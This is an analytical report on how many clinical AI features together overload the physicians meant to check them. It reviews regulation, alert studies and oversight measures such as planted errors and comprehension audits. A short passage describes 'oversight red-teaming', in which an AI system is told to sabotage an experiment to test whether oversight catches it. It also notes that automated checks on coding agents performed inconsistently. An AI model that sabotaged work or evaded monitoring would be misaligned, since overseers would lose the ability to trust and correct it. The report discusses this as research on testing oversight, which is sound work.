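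Other surveys from 2025 found similar results. In one reported by Advisory Board (2025), 29% of respondents had adopted and enforced policies on model inventories and sign-offs, while 48% were still drafting their AI policies. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not* reports a survey of finance chiefs in which 70% had some process for governing AI, but only 18% of health systems reported a mature AI programme. Hospitals may have improved since then, but UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026) still found significant gaps in strategy and validation among just over two dozen health-system leaders.

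These surveys all rely on executives' reports about their own organisations, and their questions differ. In all of them, committees are common, but detailed knowledge of which AI features are running is much less common.

### What an inventory would and would not show

Joyce and colleagues call for a central, searchable inventory of every clinical AI tool in a hospital. Each entry would record the tool's purpose, intended users and conditions of use, and the person accountable for it. Without such a list, nobody can count the features or assess their combined effects.

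But a list of features is a poor guide to anyone's workload. If a hospital's inventory has forty entries, one nurse might see three of the features twice a day each, while a physician gets 300 prompts from 25 of them. To see this difference, the hospital would also have to record how many outputs each feature sends to each group of staff, and add them up by person instead of by product.

The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires US federal agencies to keep inventories of how they use AI. Its definition of an AI system excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors. An agency may list these products anyway, but one that follows the definition could leave out the AI in its office software, where many small features are added.

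### Why safety events go unrecorded

Hospitals might learn about the total from its consequences, if staff reported them. Joyce and colleagues give several reasons why reports often leave out AI's part in an error. Clinicians may not know that a tool in their workflow uses AI. Frequent updates can change a tool's risks without changing its appearance. An error that a tool makes consistently can look like normal practice. Patients, who are often the first to notice harm, mostly can't see the tools, especially the low-risk ones.

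An AI-drafted reply might tell a patient to continue a medicine they should have stopped. The message has their physician's signature, so if the patient complains, it will be about the physician, and the hospital will probably record a communication error. The physician may not remember whether the sentence was in the draft.

This account is plausible, but it comes from a workshop and discussions with hospital leaders, developers, regulators and policy experts, and the white paper doesn't estimate how many events go unrecorded. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, reaches a similar conclusion more cautiously. It advises hospitals that existing safety systems may miss AI errors unless they are adjusted, and suggests adding AI categories to incident reports and training risk managers to recognise when AI has obscured the source of a harm.

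Duke Health has added a flag for AI to its ordinary incident form. When someone flags a report, a clinical reviewer, a monitor from the AI governance team, and the tool's owners join the usual investigation. A separate database collects complaints about problems that aren't safety events, such as a feature that fits badly into the workflow. Dashboards show leaders the number and severity of problems by tool and location.

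The Duke system comes closer than anything else in the white paper to monitoring the total. Economou works in the programme that runs it, so this is an insider's description, not an evaluation. The system also counts only problems that people notice and report. As with a log of edits, the count can fall because clinicians have become less careful, which would make AI appear safer on the dashboard.

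Joyce and colleagues want hospitals to practise "enterprise-wide risk management rather than fragmented, tool-by-tool oversight". In context, they mean that serious AI events should reach senior leaders through the hospital's existing quality and audit functions. That would help a hospital recognise a fault that appears in several departments, but it would not by itself measure how much attention the tools take up in total.

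### How European law sorts AI systems

A law can protect attention without being about attention, so the rules on AI could still cover the total indirectly. The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because of how it is used in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. It can also be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside assessment.

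Article 6(3) exempts some systems in the listed fields if they pose no significant risk of harm. The developer can rely on it if the system does at least one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work a person has already finished
- detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment
- performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

Software that arranges job applications in a uniform table might be exempt from high-risk status, but software that scores the applicants would not be. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* explains that a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Developers decide for themselves whether their software meets the conditions for exemption, but they must document the assessment and register the system.

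Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard the system's output and stop it. The institution using the system must assign competent people to oversee it. These requirements match the conditions for real oversight quite well, but they apply to each system separately, so an institution could assign the same competent person to forty systems.

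The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 without changing the text of Article 14 or the four conditions in Article 6(3). It simplified the registration of exempted systems but kept the requirement. Its larger change was to delay the high-risk duties. Those for the listed fields will start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026, and those for regulated products will start on 2 August 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The duties will generally not apply to systems in the listed fields that are already on the market by the start date, unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards.

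Under a new paragraph, AI used solely for user assistance, service efficiency, automation or convenience no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This is sensible for a feature that formats notes, but the exception covers only danger from one system's failure, and oversight can erode even when every feature works as intended.

One part of European policy does address AI systems in combination. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) rule out the Article 6(3) exemptions for any system that is part of a larger AI system whose joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas. The law firm Freshfields says only genuinely separable components with procedural or preparatory functions can stay outside the high-risk class. A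 vendor therefore could not avoid the rules by dividing a recruitment system into ten "preparatory" tools.

Under the draft guidelines, a developer also can't keep a system out of the high-risk class just by having a person review its output. According to LexBlog, the Commission says human involvement "has no effect on the classification", though the kind of involvement can help to show that a task is only preparatory.

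### How American rules depend on the reviewer

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software only if it counts as a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in the version of 29 January, applies four criteria to each software function. A function is not a device if it

1. does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace
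2. displays or analyses ordinary medical information
3. supports a health professional's decision without replacing their judgement
4. lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation.

Drug-interaction alerts, reminders for preventive care and summaries of patient data are among the FDA's examples of functions that can fall outside device regulation.

The FDA considers automation bias under the fourth criterion. In its view, a function for urgent decisions doesn't meet the criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the recommendation. The same reasoning could apply to a physician who has no time to review the outputs of forty features, but the FDA considers the urgency of the task, not the number of other outputs the physician has to review. The guidance also recommends presenting information in a way that avoids overload, but this applies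 to the information about a single function.

When a product combines device and non-device functions, the law allows the FDA to also consider how the non-device functions affect the safety of the device function. In principle, this could let the agency ask whether a stream of reminders distracts users from a regulated alarm in the same product. This authority would not cover reminders from another vendor.

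Since January 2025, a second set of US rules has required makers of certified health-record software to disclose 31 facts about each predictive decision-support feature, including its training data, known limitations and update history. Clinicians must have access to these facts while they work, according to the guide *ONC HTI-1*. The set of facts is often called a "model card".

In December 2025, ASTP/ONC, the government office that certifies record software, proposed removing the model card requirement entirely (*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). The office cites a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The repeal would take effect on the day the final rule is published (Holland & Knight, 2026). In August 2026, the office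 still listed the rule as a proposal.

The complaint about usefulness is partly fair, because a physician with eight minutes for a patient is unlikely to read 31 facts about a risk score. The cards could still help the few people who approve features and check what an update has changed, who would lose a standard source of information if the repeal goes through.

### One drafted reply, then forty features

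A feature that drafts replies to patients would face few of these rules. The EU does not list writing to patients as a high-risk use, so the developer would not need an exemption. That could change if the software counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, or if it also ranked emergency patients by urgency.

The FDA's rules are harder to apply, because the reply is written for a patient but goes to a physician first. The FDA treats software that makes recommendations directly to patients as a device. If the physician is the intended user, the draft can fall outside device regulation if it also meets the other criteria. A draft usually recommends one course of action instead of listing several. The FDA now intends not to enforce its requirements for such functions when only one option is clinically appropriate, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical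 Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has not defined how developers should judge this.

The physician's review therefore carries legal weight in the United States that it does not have in the EU. The FDA's criteria depend on what the developer intends the physician to do, not on how many physicians read the drafts. In Biro's simulation, most of the physicians missed most of the serious faults.

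California's law on patient messages applies more directly to what physicians do. According to Idem Labs, it requires either a clinician's review or a disclosure that generative AI wrote the message, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $25,000. A clinic could have trouble proving from its log of sent messages that a clinician reviewed them.

The table gives the most likely result for one drafted reply and for a hospital with forty features of a similar kind.

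| Rule | One drafted reply | Forty features |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties | Probably none | None, unless some of them jointly influence a high-risk decision |
| EU duty on staff's AI literacy | Applies | Applies to all forty |
| FDA device rules | Probably none | The FDA applies its criteria to each function |
| US model cards | 31 facts, if the feature counts as predictive decision support | Up to 1,240 facts |
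| California's law on patient messages | Review or disclosure | Review or disclosure for each AI-written message |

Almost nothing changes legally when the hospital adds the fortieth feature. None of these rules limits how many outputs one person may have to review or requires anyone to count them.

The literacy duty comes closest to a general duty, because it covers all the AI an institution uses and takes account of the context in which people use it. A training course could reasonably warn staff about the combined effect of many features. But the 2026 amendments weakened the duty. Institutions now have to "take measures to support" their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. There is also little reason to expect much from training, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that it does not prevent automation bias.

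Under ordinary negligence law, which is not limited to single features, a patient's lawyer could argue that a hospital gave a physician more to check than anyone could manage, whatever the status of each tool. That might give hospitals a reason to watch the total, but a court would consider the argument only after a patient had been hurt and had traced the injury to the workload.

### The case for judging features singly

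Regulators and hospitals have good reasons to review each feature separately. A feature that files faxes doesn't need as much scrutiny as one that recommends chemotherapy, and reviewers can only tell them apart by looking at each. University Hospitals in Cleveland is refining its intake process to match oversight to risk, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI and data rules CIOs won't leave behind in 2026*.

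Committees are already short of time. Most health systems get four to six new AI submissions a month, while half finalise fewer than three decisions, according to Elion's press release *New Report Finds Health Systems Overwhelmed by AI Demand*. The release is based on a survey and on interviews with leaders from more than 20 health systems. If a committee gets five submissions a month and decides on two, it will have 36 waiting after a year. Some of these would help patients, and every extra question the committee asks delays them further.

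Reviewing combinations of features would take much more work than reviewing each feature separately. Forty features form 780 pairs, and a forty-first would add forty more. A committee could not approve any feature if it first had to rule out every harmful interaction.

Responsibility is also clearer when each feature has an owner. If the drafted replies start giving bad advice, the hospital needs one person who can switch them off the same day. Joyce and colleagues consider accountability for each tool essential, and say that hospitals often lack it. A committee with a vague duty to watch "overall AI risk" might do less good than forty people who each know which feature they are responsible for.

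These are strong arguments for keeping single-feature review, but they don't show that it is enough. A hospital can assign an owner to each feature and also have someone add up the prompts. That person doesn't need to review 780 pairs, only to count the prompts each group of staff receives and measure in some way how well the staff respond.

### Why each owner wants one more prompt

Reviewing features one at a time also has a bias that more careful reviewers would not remove. The department that owns a prompt gets most of the benefit, but the prompt takes attention from everyone who sees it. Economists call this kind of problem a tragedy of the commons, after a shared pasture that each herder has reason to overgraze.

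Suppose a hospital has *N* departments. A new prompt brings its owner a benefit *b* and costs the staff *c* in time and missed warnings, spread evenly over all departments. The owner gains from adding the prompt if

*b* > *c* / *N*,

but the hospital as a whole gains only if

*b* > *c*.

If a prompt has a benefit of 10 for the department that owns it and a harm of 40 shared equally among 40 departments, the owner gains 10 and bears only 1 of the harm. The hospital as a whole loses 30. If all 40 departments add a prompt for the same reason, each gains 10 from its own prompt and loses 40 from all the prompts combined. Each department ends up 30 worse off, even though it benefited from adding its own prompt.

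The drawbacks are harder to see than the benefits. A billing department can report how much revenue its prompts brought in. Physicians lose a few seconds at a time, and someone may close a drug alert too quickly without anyone connecting the mistake to the billing prompts.

There is little direct evidence that owners behave this way, but some facts are consistent with it. Most of the ward pop-ups in the Duke study by Elias and colleagues served record-keeping or billing, and very few concerned patient safety. Prompts about diagnoses can also earn their owners a lot of money. Idem Labs reports that a federal watchdog's February 2026 guidance named AI-generated coding prompts as a possible way to abuse Medicare payments. A month earlier, Kaiser Permanente had agreed to pay $556 million to settle claims related to automated methods of finding diagnoses it had not yet billed for. Both examples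 concern improper billing rather than distraction.

The problem looks worse in the model than it is in some ways. Many owners are clinicians who see their own prompts and bear more than a fortieth of the burden. Physicians complain, and vendors lose customers if their software becomes unbearable. A reviewer could also correct the bias without examining any combinations, by counting the full burden *c* against each new prompt. But that burden depends on how many prompts the staff already get, so the reviewer would first need to know the total.

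### Whether existing safety systems cover the total

Hospitals had systems for finding harm long before they had AI. Joyce and colleagues point to the conditions that hospitals must meet to treat Medicare patients, accreditation, and payment schemes that penalise preventable harm. None is limited to a particular technology, so a patient who gets the wrong dose counts as injured whether the cause was a tired nurse, a bad summary or staff distracted by forty AI features.

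This is the best reason to doubt step 5. If a hospital tracks injuries well, it is already watching the outcome that matters most and may not need a separate count of prompts.

However, a general count of injuries is slow to show a problem. Suppose careless checking lets 30 more errors through each day, as in the example with forty features, and one in a hundred causes an injury that the hospital records. That makes nine more injuries a month. If the hospital normally records 200, the figure will vary by about 14 a month through chance alone. Even if nothing else changed, the hospital would need about ten months of data before the increase stood out clearly, and it still would not know the cause.

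Near misses are more common than injuries and could give an earlier warning. But a near miss enters the records only if somebody catches the error and reports it, which depends on the same attention that may be declining.

Outside audits can find what a hospital's own reports miss. Idem Labs describes an audit, published by Ontario's Auditor General in May 2026, of 20 vendors of AI scribes approved for the province's doctors. All 20 scribes produced inaccuracies. Nine made things up, 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and 17 missed important details about mental health. These products had already passed an official selection, which is good evidence that approval alone does not guarantee accurate output.

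The Ontario results also cover each product separately. They do not show how many of the errors doctors would have caught, or whether doctors would have caught fewer if they also had to check drafted replies, risk scores and billing prompts. An auditor could find out by following a sample of doctors through a working day and checking everything they approved from every AI feature.

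## Ways to protect attention, and how well they work

A hospital that added up its prompts and found its physicians overloaded could remove prompts, change how they look or who gets them, limit the total for each person, test how well people check, or drop some checks altogether. The table shows which step of the argument each measure acts on and what kind of evidence supports it.

| Measure | Step it acts on | Evidence so far |
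|---|---|---|
| Removing alerts | 1 and 2 | Several before-and-after projects and a randomised trial |
| Changing how alerts look or who gets them | Mainly 2 | Small randomised trials with mixed results |
| Limiting the total per person | 1 and 5 | Long use in industry, mostly designs in medicine |
| Testing the reviewers | 3 and 5 | Long use in airports, mostly proposals for AI features |
| Dropping a check that adds nothing | 1 and 3 | Mostly argument |

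None of them directly stops an error from spreading from one feature to another (step 4).

### Removing alerts

At the end of 2017, Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio had nearly 170 pop-up alerts for physicians and other prescribers. Chaparro, Hussain and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Interruptive Alert Burden Using Quality Improvement Methodology*, found that 25 of them produced 90% of the interruptions. By October 2018, a small team working on those 25 had cut weekly interruptions from 7,250 to 4,400, even though the hospital added several new alerts in the meantime.

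Many of the alerts had gone to the wrong people or fired for the wrong reasons. Radiologists and pathologists got alerts about tasks they may not have been able to perform. Another alert fired several hundred times for one patient because it stopped only after a nurse completed some documentation, and nothing on the screen explained this to the physicians. A hospital can evidently remove many interruptions without making difficult judgements about risk.

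Chaparro and colleagues checked whether two tasks suffered when they cut back the alerts for them. After they switched off an alert about reviewing patients' tobacco history, staff reviewed it just as often as before, so the alert had apparently achieved nothing. After they restricted an alert about signing admission orders, physicians signed slightly fewer orders within 24 hours, so that alert seems to have helped a little. They did not measure whether prescribers responded better to the remaining alerts or whether patients did better.

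Children's Hospital Association's *How One Hospital Reduced EMR Alerts by 52%* (2026) describes a more recent project at Valley Children's Healthcare, which cut the time its staff spent on alerts by 55%, from 143 to 65 hours a month. The hospital's director of quality, Jacqueline Crouch, says caregivers now pay attention when an alert fires. But time fell slightly more than the number of alerts, so staff spent about 5% less time on each alert. Attention may still have improved, since clearer alerts take less time to read, but these figures don't show that it did.

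Valley Children's also switched off the alerts from its early-warning system for children whose condition is getting worse, because staff were noticing the decline before the alerts arrived. The hospital reports no evidence that staff have since been slower to call for help. That is reassuring, but it is the hospital's own account and gives no figures on delays.

Some projects have measured how people responded to the remaining alerts. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, a review of 60 articles, includes one in which pharmacists accepted 4.9% of interaction alerts before some were deactivated and 15.6% afterwards. Removing alerts that pharmacists always ignored could raise the acceptance rate even if nobody read the remaining ones more carefully. The same effect could explain the fall in overrides from 93% to 86% at the children's hospital.

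A randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units comes closer to showing a benefit for patients. The units switched, at different times, to a system that warned physicians only about drug combinations considered high-risk in intensive care. AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs* reports that the number of high-risk combinations given to patients fell by 12%. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024) adds that patients had shorter stays, and that monitoring improved when physicians could not avoid a risky combination. However, four of the units had no interaction alerts before the trial, so the new system presumably added alerts there. The 12% fall would therefore combine the benefits of removing bad alerts and introducing good ones.

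### Filters that hide alerts

An AI filter checks each alert as it arises and hides those that seem useless. Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, found ten hospital studies that used AI to improve medication alerts. Hospitals had put the AI-based alerts into practice in only two of these studies, and none of the ten tested its model on outside data. *Beyond Human Error*, a later review of medication safety in intensive care, found mostly simulations. It calls for trials to show that filtered alerts are as safe as unfiltered ones.

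*Veritas-RPM* (2026) describes a filter for monitoring patients remotely, which correctly dismissed 83.7% of false alerts in simulated cases. That figure leaves out how many true alerts such a filter would hide. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 alerts matter, and that a filter removes 83.7% of the other 980 but also hides one of the 20. The share of alerts that matter rises from 2% to about 11%. Whether patients are safer depends on how clinicians respond. If they act on a share *r* of the important alerts without the filter and *r*′ of those still visible with it, and the filter hides a share *h*, more important alerts get a response only if

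(1 − *h*) × *r*′ > *r*.

Clinicians who had been acting on half of the important alerts would need to act on about 53% of those that remain to catch as many as before. That seems achievable, but the calculation treats all important alerts as equally serious. If the filter hid one warning about a fatal overdose, the harm could outweigh the benefit of making 19 milder warnings easier to notice.

A filter trained on clinicians' past responses may also perpetuate poor decisions, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns. In the study by Edrees and colleagues, reviewers judged almost every override of a high-priority interaction alert inappropriate. A filter trained on those overrides might hide the alerts that clinicians most needed to see.

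Even muting alerts for a few hours can hide a true one. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) examined the second version of Epic's sepsis model in 31,951 hospital stays. The model ran silently, so its alerts did not affect care. The researchers measured its accuracy by the AUC, the chance that it scores a patient about to develop sepsis above one who is not. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.62 when they assessed each prediction separately, and 0.53 when they assumed that each alert muted any others for the next eight hours.

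Suppose an alert fires at 6 p.m. and mutes the others until 2 a.m., and the patient develops sepsis at 3 a.m. The first alert counts as false because it came more than eight hours early. Any alert between 7 p.m. and 2 a.m. would have counted as correct, but nobody sees it because it is muted. Tuttle and colleagues think this happens because patients who develop sepsis often set off false alarms first. They modelled the muting rather than observing it, and used a version of the model that had not been adapted to the hospitals' own patients. A physician who saw the 6 p.m. alert might also have watched the patient more closely. Still, the result is a good reason to test muting before using it.

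### Changing how alerts look and who gets them

Better presentation could reduce spillover (step 2) by helping clinicians tell useful alerts from useless ones. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed 39 studies of medication alerts. In the 22 that looked for changes to prescriptions, prescribers accepted an average of 39% of the advice in pop-ups and 62% of the advice delivered in other ways. Four of the seven alternatives to pop-ups alerted a pharmacist, who could then advise the prescriber.

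Hussain and colleagues concluded that only this tailoring to clinical roles appeared to raise acceptance. They suggest that prescribers may find a pharmacist's advice more polite, and that pharmacists filter out irrelevant advice. If so, prescribers were responding to a better selection of advice, and pharmacists were reading the rest for them. That may be a sensible division of labour, but pharmacists get alert fatigue too, and in the UCSF overdose case the pharmacist also ignored the alerts. Four studies, mostly on topics like antibiotics and kidney dosing, are also a small basis for a general rule.

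Acceptance rates depend heavily on how researchers count them. In one study in the review, prescribers' acceptance rate for alerts was 18% counting only clicks in the pop-up, but 47% counting later changes to the order as well. One hospital's physicians could therefore appear far more attentive than another's just because the two hospitals used different methods.

Tiered alerts look or behave differently depending on the severity of the risk. Hussain and colleagues found no sign that tiering raised acceptance, but *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes a comparison by Paterno and colleagues in which clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe interaction alerts at a hospital with tiers and 34% at one without. The 100% may not reflect attention, because a hospital would get the same figure if its top tier simply blocked the order.

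The two findings are compatible. Hussain and colleagues excluded alerts that were very hard to override. They also excluded studies that examined general changes to a system but reported only the most urgent alerts. Tiering may therefore help clinicians notice a few dangerous alerts while barely changing the average. Since the check is meant to catch dangerous errors, the average is a poor measure of whether tiers work.

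Careful redesign can improve how clinicians respond to a single alert. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* reports a randomised trial that compared a commercial alert recommending beta-blockers, a type of heart drug, with a redesigned version. Clinicians engaged with 62% of the 106 redesigned alerts rather than dismissing them outright, compared with 28% of the 59 commercial ones. They prescribed the drug after 14% of the redesigned alerts and none of the commercial ones. These differences are large, but the trial included few alerts, and about six in seven of the redesigned ones still led to no prescription.

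Plausible changes can also fail. In *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support*, nurses often said they ignored a flu-vaccine alert because they thought a physician had to sign the order. The researchers rewrote the alert to make clear that no physician's signature was needed, and randomly assigned patients to the old or new version. The new wording hardly reduced how often the alert fired. A hospital that had relied on the nurses' explanation without testing the change would probably have considered the problem solved.

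Improvements may not last, either. In *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020) analysed 2.7 million medication alerts at a hospital in Seoul that showed them as a line of text below the order instead of as a pop-up. Physicians overrode 61.9% of the alerts, a lower rate than in most studies of pop-ups. But overrides began to rise more steeply after about a year, and physicians' rates were on average 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. The rise was greater among physicians who got more alerts. The researchers had no comparison group and did not review whether the overrides were appropriate, so the rise may reflect fatigue or greater skill at spotting irrelevant alerts.

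A well-designed interruption can still be worth adding. In *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*, the share of patients given the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30% after a pop-up about sinus infections was introduced. The pop-up fired about 3,000 times, and clinicians acknowledged it in a median of seven seconds. But the improvement in prescribing doesn't show whether clinicians paid less attention to other alerts. A hospital could add many alerts that each succeed in a trial like this and still end up with too many.

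### Limits on the total

Oil refineries and chemical plants have tried to limit the total number of alarms each person receives. An accident at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, prompted this. In July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the plant, and an explosion followed about five hours later. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that the two operators had received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every two or three seconds. They could not have read them all or worked out which one mattered.

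In 1999, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association published a guide to alarm systems, known as EEMUA 191. The International Society of Automation followed with a standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009. Both recommend an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes in normal operation, or roughly 150 a day. ISA-18.2 treats about 300 a day as the most an operator can manage. After a serious disturbance, the EEMUA target is no more than ten alarms in the first ten minutes.

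These are recommended targets, and many plants have missed them by a wide margin. A widely quoted industry benchmark from the 2000s put the average at about 1,200 alarms a day in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation. The targets rest largely on engineering judgement about how long an operator needs to respond, not on trials showing that plants below the limit have fewer accidents. Their main advantage is that they are set per operator, so an engineer who wants to add an alarm has to consider how many that operator already gets.

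Medicine has little that compares. Chaparro and colleagues chose their target, a 35% cut in alerts, by consensus because they found little data on how many alerts are acceptable. *A Clinical Decision Support System for Post-Surgical Cardiovascular Remote Monitoring* describes a design with a ceiling on alerts for each hospital unit and a planned log for reviewing suppressed alerts. Such a ceiling would limit alerts from one system, but not everything else that reaches a nurse on the unit.

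For AI features, a limit on interruptions would leave out most of the work. A drafted reply makes no sound and blocks nothing, yet the hospital relies on a physician to read it. A better limit would count every output that somebody is supposed to check, weighted by how long a proper check takes. If feature *i* sends a person *n*ᵢ outputs a day, each needing *v*ᵢ minutes, and the person has *T* minutes for checking, the limit is

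Σ *n*ᵢ *v*ᵢ ≤ *T*.

The table applies this to an invented physician.

| Output | Number a day | Time for a proper check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 20 | 20 seconds | 7 minutes |
| Billing codes | 20 | 30 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Drafted replies | 30 | 2 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Chart summaries | 15 | 5 minutes | 75 minutes |

Checking everything would take just over two and a half hours. The alerts account for less than 5% of that, so a limit on interruptions would still let the hospital double the number of drafts without anyone noticing a problem. If the physician has only an hour a day for checking, the hospital has to provide more time, reduce the outputs, or accept that some of them don't count as reviewed.

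The weakness of this measure is that someone has to decide what a proper check is. A department that wants to add a feature has reason to claim the feature's output takes five seconds to review. The hospital could get a fairer estimate by timing careful reviewers on outputs that contain known errors. Viewing times and counts of recent alerts are easier to collect and could provide early warnings, but they show how people currently respond, not how long a proper check takes.

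A fixed limit also ignores how busy people are. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes a limit that varies, using the example of a sailor who monitors cybersecurity alerts on a submarine. The system would estimate the sailor's workload from data such as the number of nearby vessels and recent manoeuvres. It would hold back low-value alerts when the workload was high, but interrupt more readily when open communications made an attack more likely. Conklin and colleagues have not tested whether these signals predict how well sailors review alerts.

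Any limit on prompts forces people to decide which ones to drop, and they may disagree about what makes a prompt valuable. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with rules or respond to safety events. The people who received the alerts wanted them to change care and improve outcomes. Administrators would presumably keep a compliance prompt that clinicians would drop first. Departments could also get around a limit by putting several requests into one pop-up.

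### Testing the reviewers

People who have enough time to check may still not do it, so an institution can plant errors to see whether they are caught. Airports do this with software that inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. The screener learns afterwards that it was a test. Airports can then measure how often screeners notice dangerous items that passengers almost never carry. The test images also make such items less rare on the screen, which might counteract the low-prevalence effect. It is harder to establish whether they help screeners find real bombs, because screeners encounter so few.

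Planted errors revealed poor checking of AI output in both Biro's simulation and Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. Neither study tested whether planting errors regularly would improve checking.

A hospital could do the same in live use. Suppose 20 physicians each get 30 drafted replies a day, and the hospital plants an error in one draft in 200. In a month of 22 working days, it plants 66 errors. If the physicians catch 40, the hospital can estimate their catch rate at 61%, give or take about 12 percentage points. This rate is the share *c*ᵢ in the formula for errors that get through, and the hospital cannot measure it by testing the software alone. Planting errors would also let the hospital see whether people check less carefully after a new feature arrives, which addresses step 5.

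The software running the test must block any draft that still contains a planted error after a physician's review, so that it never reaches a patient. Each physician would see only about three planted errors a month, too few to judge individuals fairly. The planted errors should include omissions, which are the hardest to notice. If only 0.1% of real drafts are wrong, planted errors would outnumber real ones by five to one. That might make physicians more careful, in which case the measured catch rate would apply only while the planting continued.

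Conklin and colleagues want their system to make the sailor regularly review a random sample of the cases that the AI would otherwise have handled alone. This avoids deceiving anyone, and it should keep the sailor in practice and make complacency less likely. The system would also record every case it didn't show the sailor, so that someone could later check whether any was a real attack. Both ideas seem sensible, but the design is untested.

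Another proposal is to test whether people understand the work they have approved. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) focuses on AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code. Independent auditors would choose an important piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They would then question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a student about a thesis, and those people could not use AI during the meeting.

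Staff would need to understand the design and the implementation's behavior thoroughly, and know the main findings well. They would not have to explain a model's inner workings better than the rest of the field can. Each important part would have to be understood by somebody in the group, but no one would have to know everything. If the group failed, it would have to stop that work, and any release that depended on it, until it had fixed the problem. A unit that failed repeatedly could lose its authority to release anything and have to withdraw earlier releases.

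Bodkin and colleagues have not tested the audits. They cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1996) in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Expecting an audit might therefore lead staff to check their work better, even work that auditors never select. But staff could also approve work without reading it and study it only when auditors called a meeting. The audit would then show that they could understand the work, but not whether they understood it when they approved it.

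The same paper discusses "oversight red-teaming", a proposal by Chan and colleagues that resembles planted errors more closely. A company would instruct an AI system to sabotage an experiment, then see whether the company's oversight caught the attempt. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this mainly tests automated oversight, whereas their own proposal tests people.

A hospital could adapt the comprehension audit to AI-written notes. An auditor might ask a physician who has just signed a discharge summary why the patient stopped taking a blood thinner. A physician who didn't know would probably have missed an error in the summary. The test would take a few minutes per note, so the hospital could use it only on a small sample.

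### Dropping a check that adds nothing

Some checks may fail these tests, and the hospital then has to decide whether to keep them. A physician who confirms nearly every billing code without looking is a weak safeguard. Suppose 1% of the codes are wrong, the physician catches 5% of those, and each confirmation takes 10 seconds. The physician then spends about 5.6 hours for each error corrected. That is too long for a minor billing error, and the physician could spend the time on outputs where checking matters more.

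Dropping a check with a low catch rate makes sense when the errors are minor or reversible, or when something else catches them better. If the feature suggested chemotherapy doses, a catch rate of 5% would instead be a reason to repair the check or switch off the feature, because sending the doses through unread would formally accept a process that was already dangerous.

When those conditions hold, removing the check is more honest than keeping it. Suppose a feature produces 100 outputs a day and 2% are wrong. The committee that approved it assumed reviewers would catch 90% of the errors, but they catch 10%.

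| | Errors that get through each day |
|---|---|
| What the committee assumed | 0.2 |
| What happens now | 1.8 |
| Without the check | 2.0 |

Dropping the check raises the feature's estimated risk tenfold, but it raises actual errors by only about a ninth. The committee will probably find the estimated increase alarming, and it should, because most of that risk was already there with the check in place. If the hospital kept the check, it could go on believing the figure of 0.2, which is too low.

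A hospital could abuse this argument by giving physicians too little time and then declaring their checks useless. Before dropping a check, the hospital should test whether physicians catch planted errors when they are not rushed. If they do, the workload is the problem, and reducing it could make the check effective again.

If the hospital drops the check, the committee should approve the feature again on the assumption that nobody will catch its errors. The hospital also needs another way to find them, such as a named person who audits a random sample and can switch the feature off. An automated check might do some of the auditing, but the hospital would have to test it first, since automated checks on coding agents performed well in some tests and badly in others.

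If a clinic stops reviewing AI-written replies, responsibility for them has to change as well. An unread reply should not go out under a physician's name, because the patient will assume the physician wrote or at least read it. In California, the clinic would have to tell the patient that AI wrote the message. Removing the reviewer could also bring the feature under the FDA's device rules.
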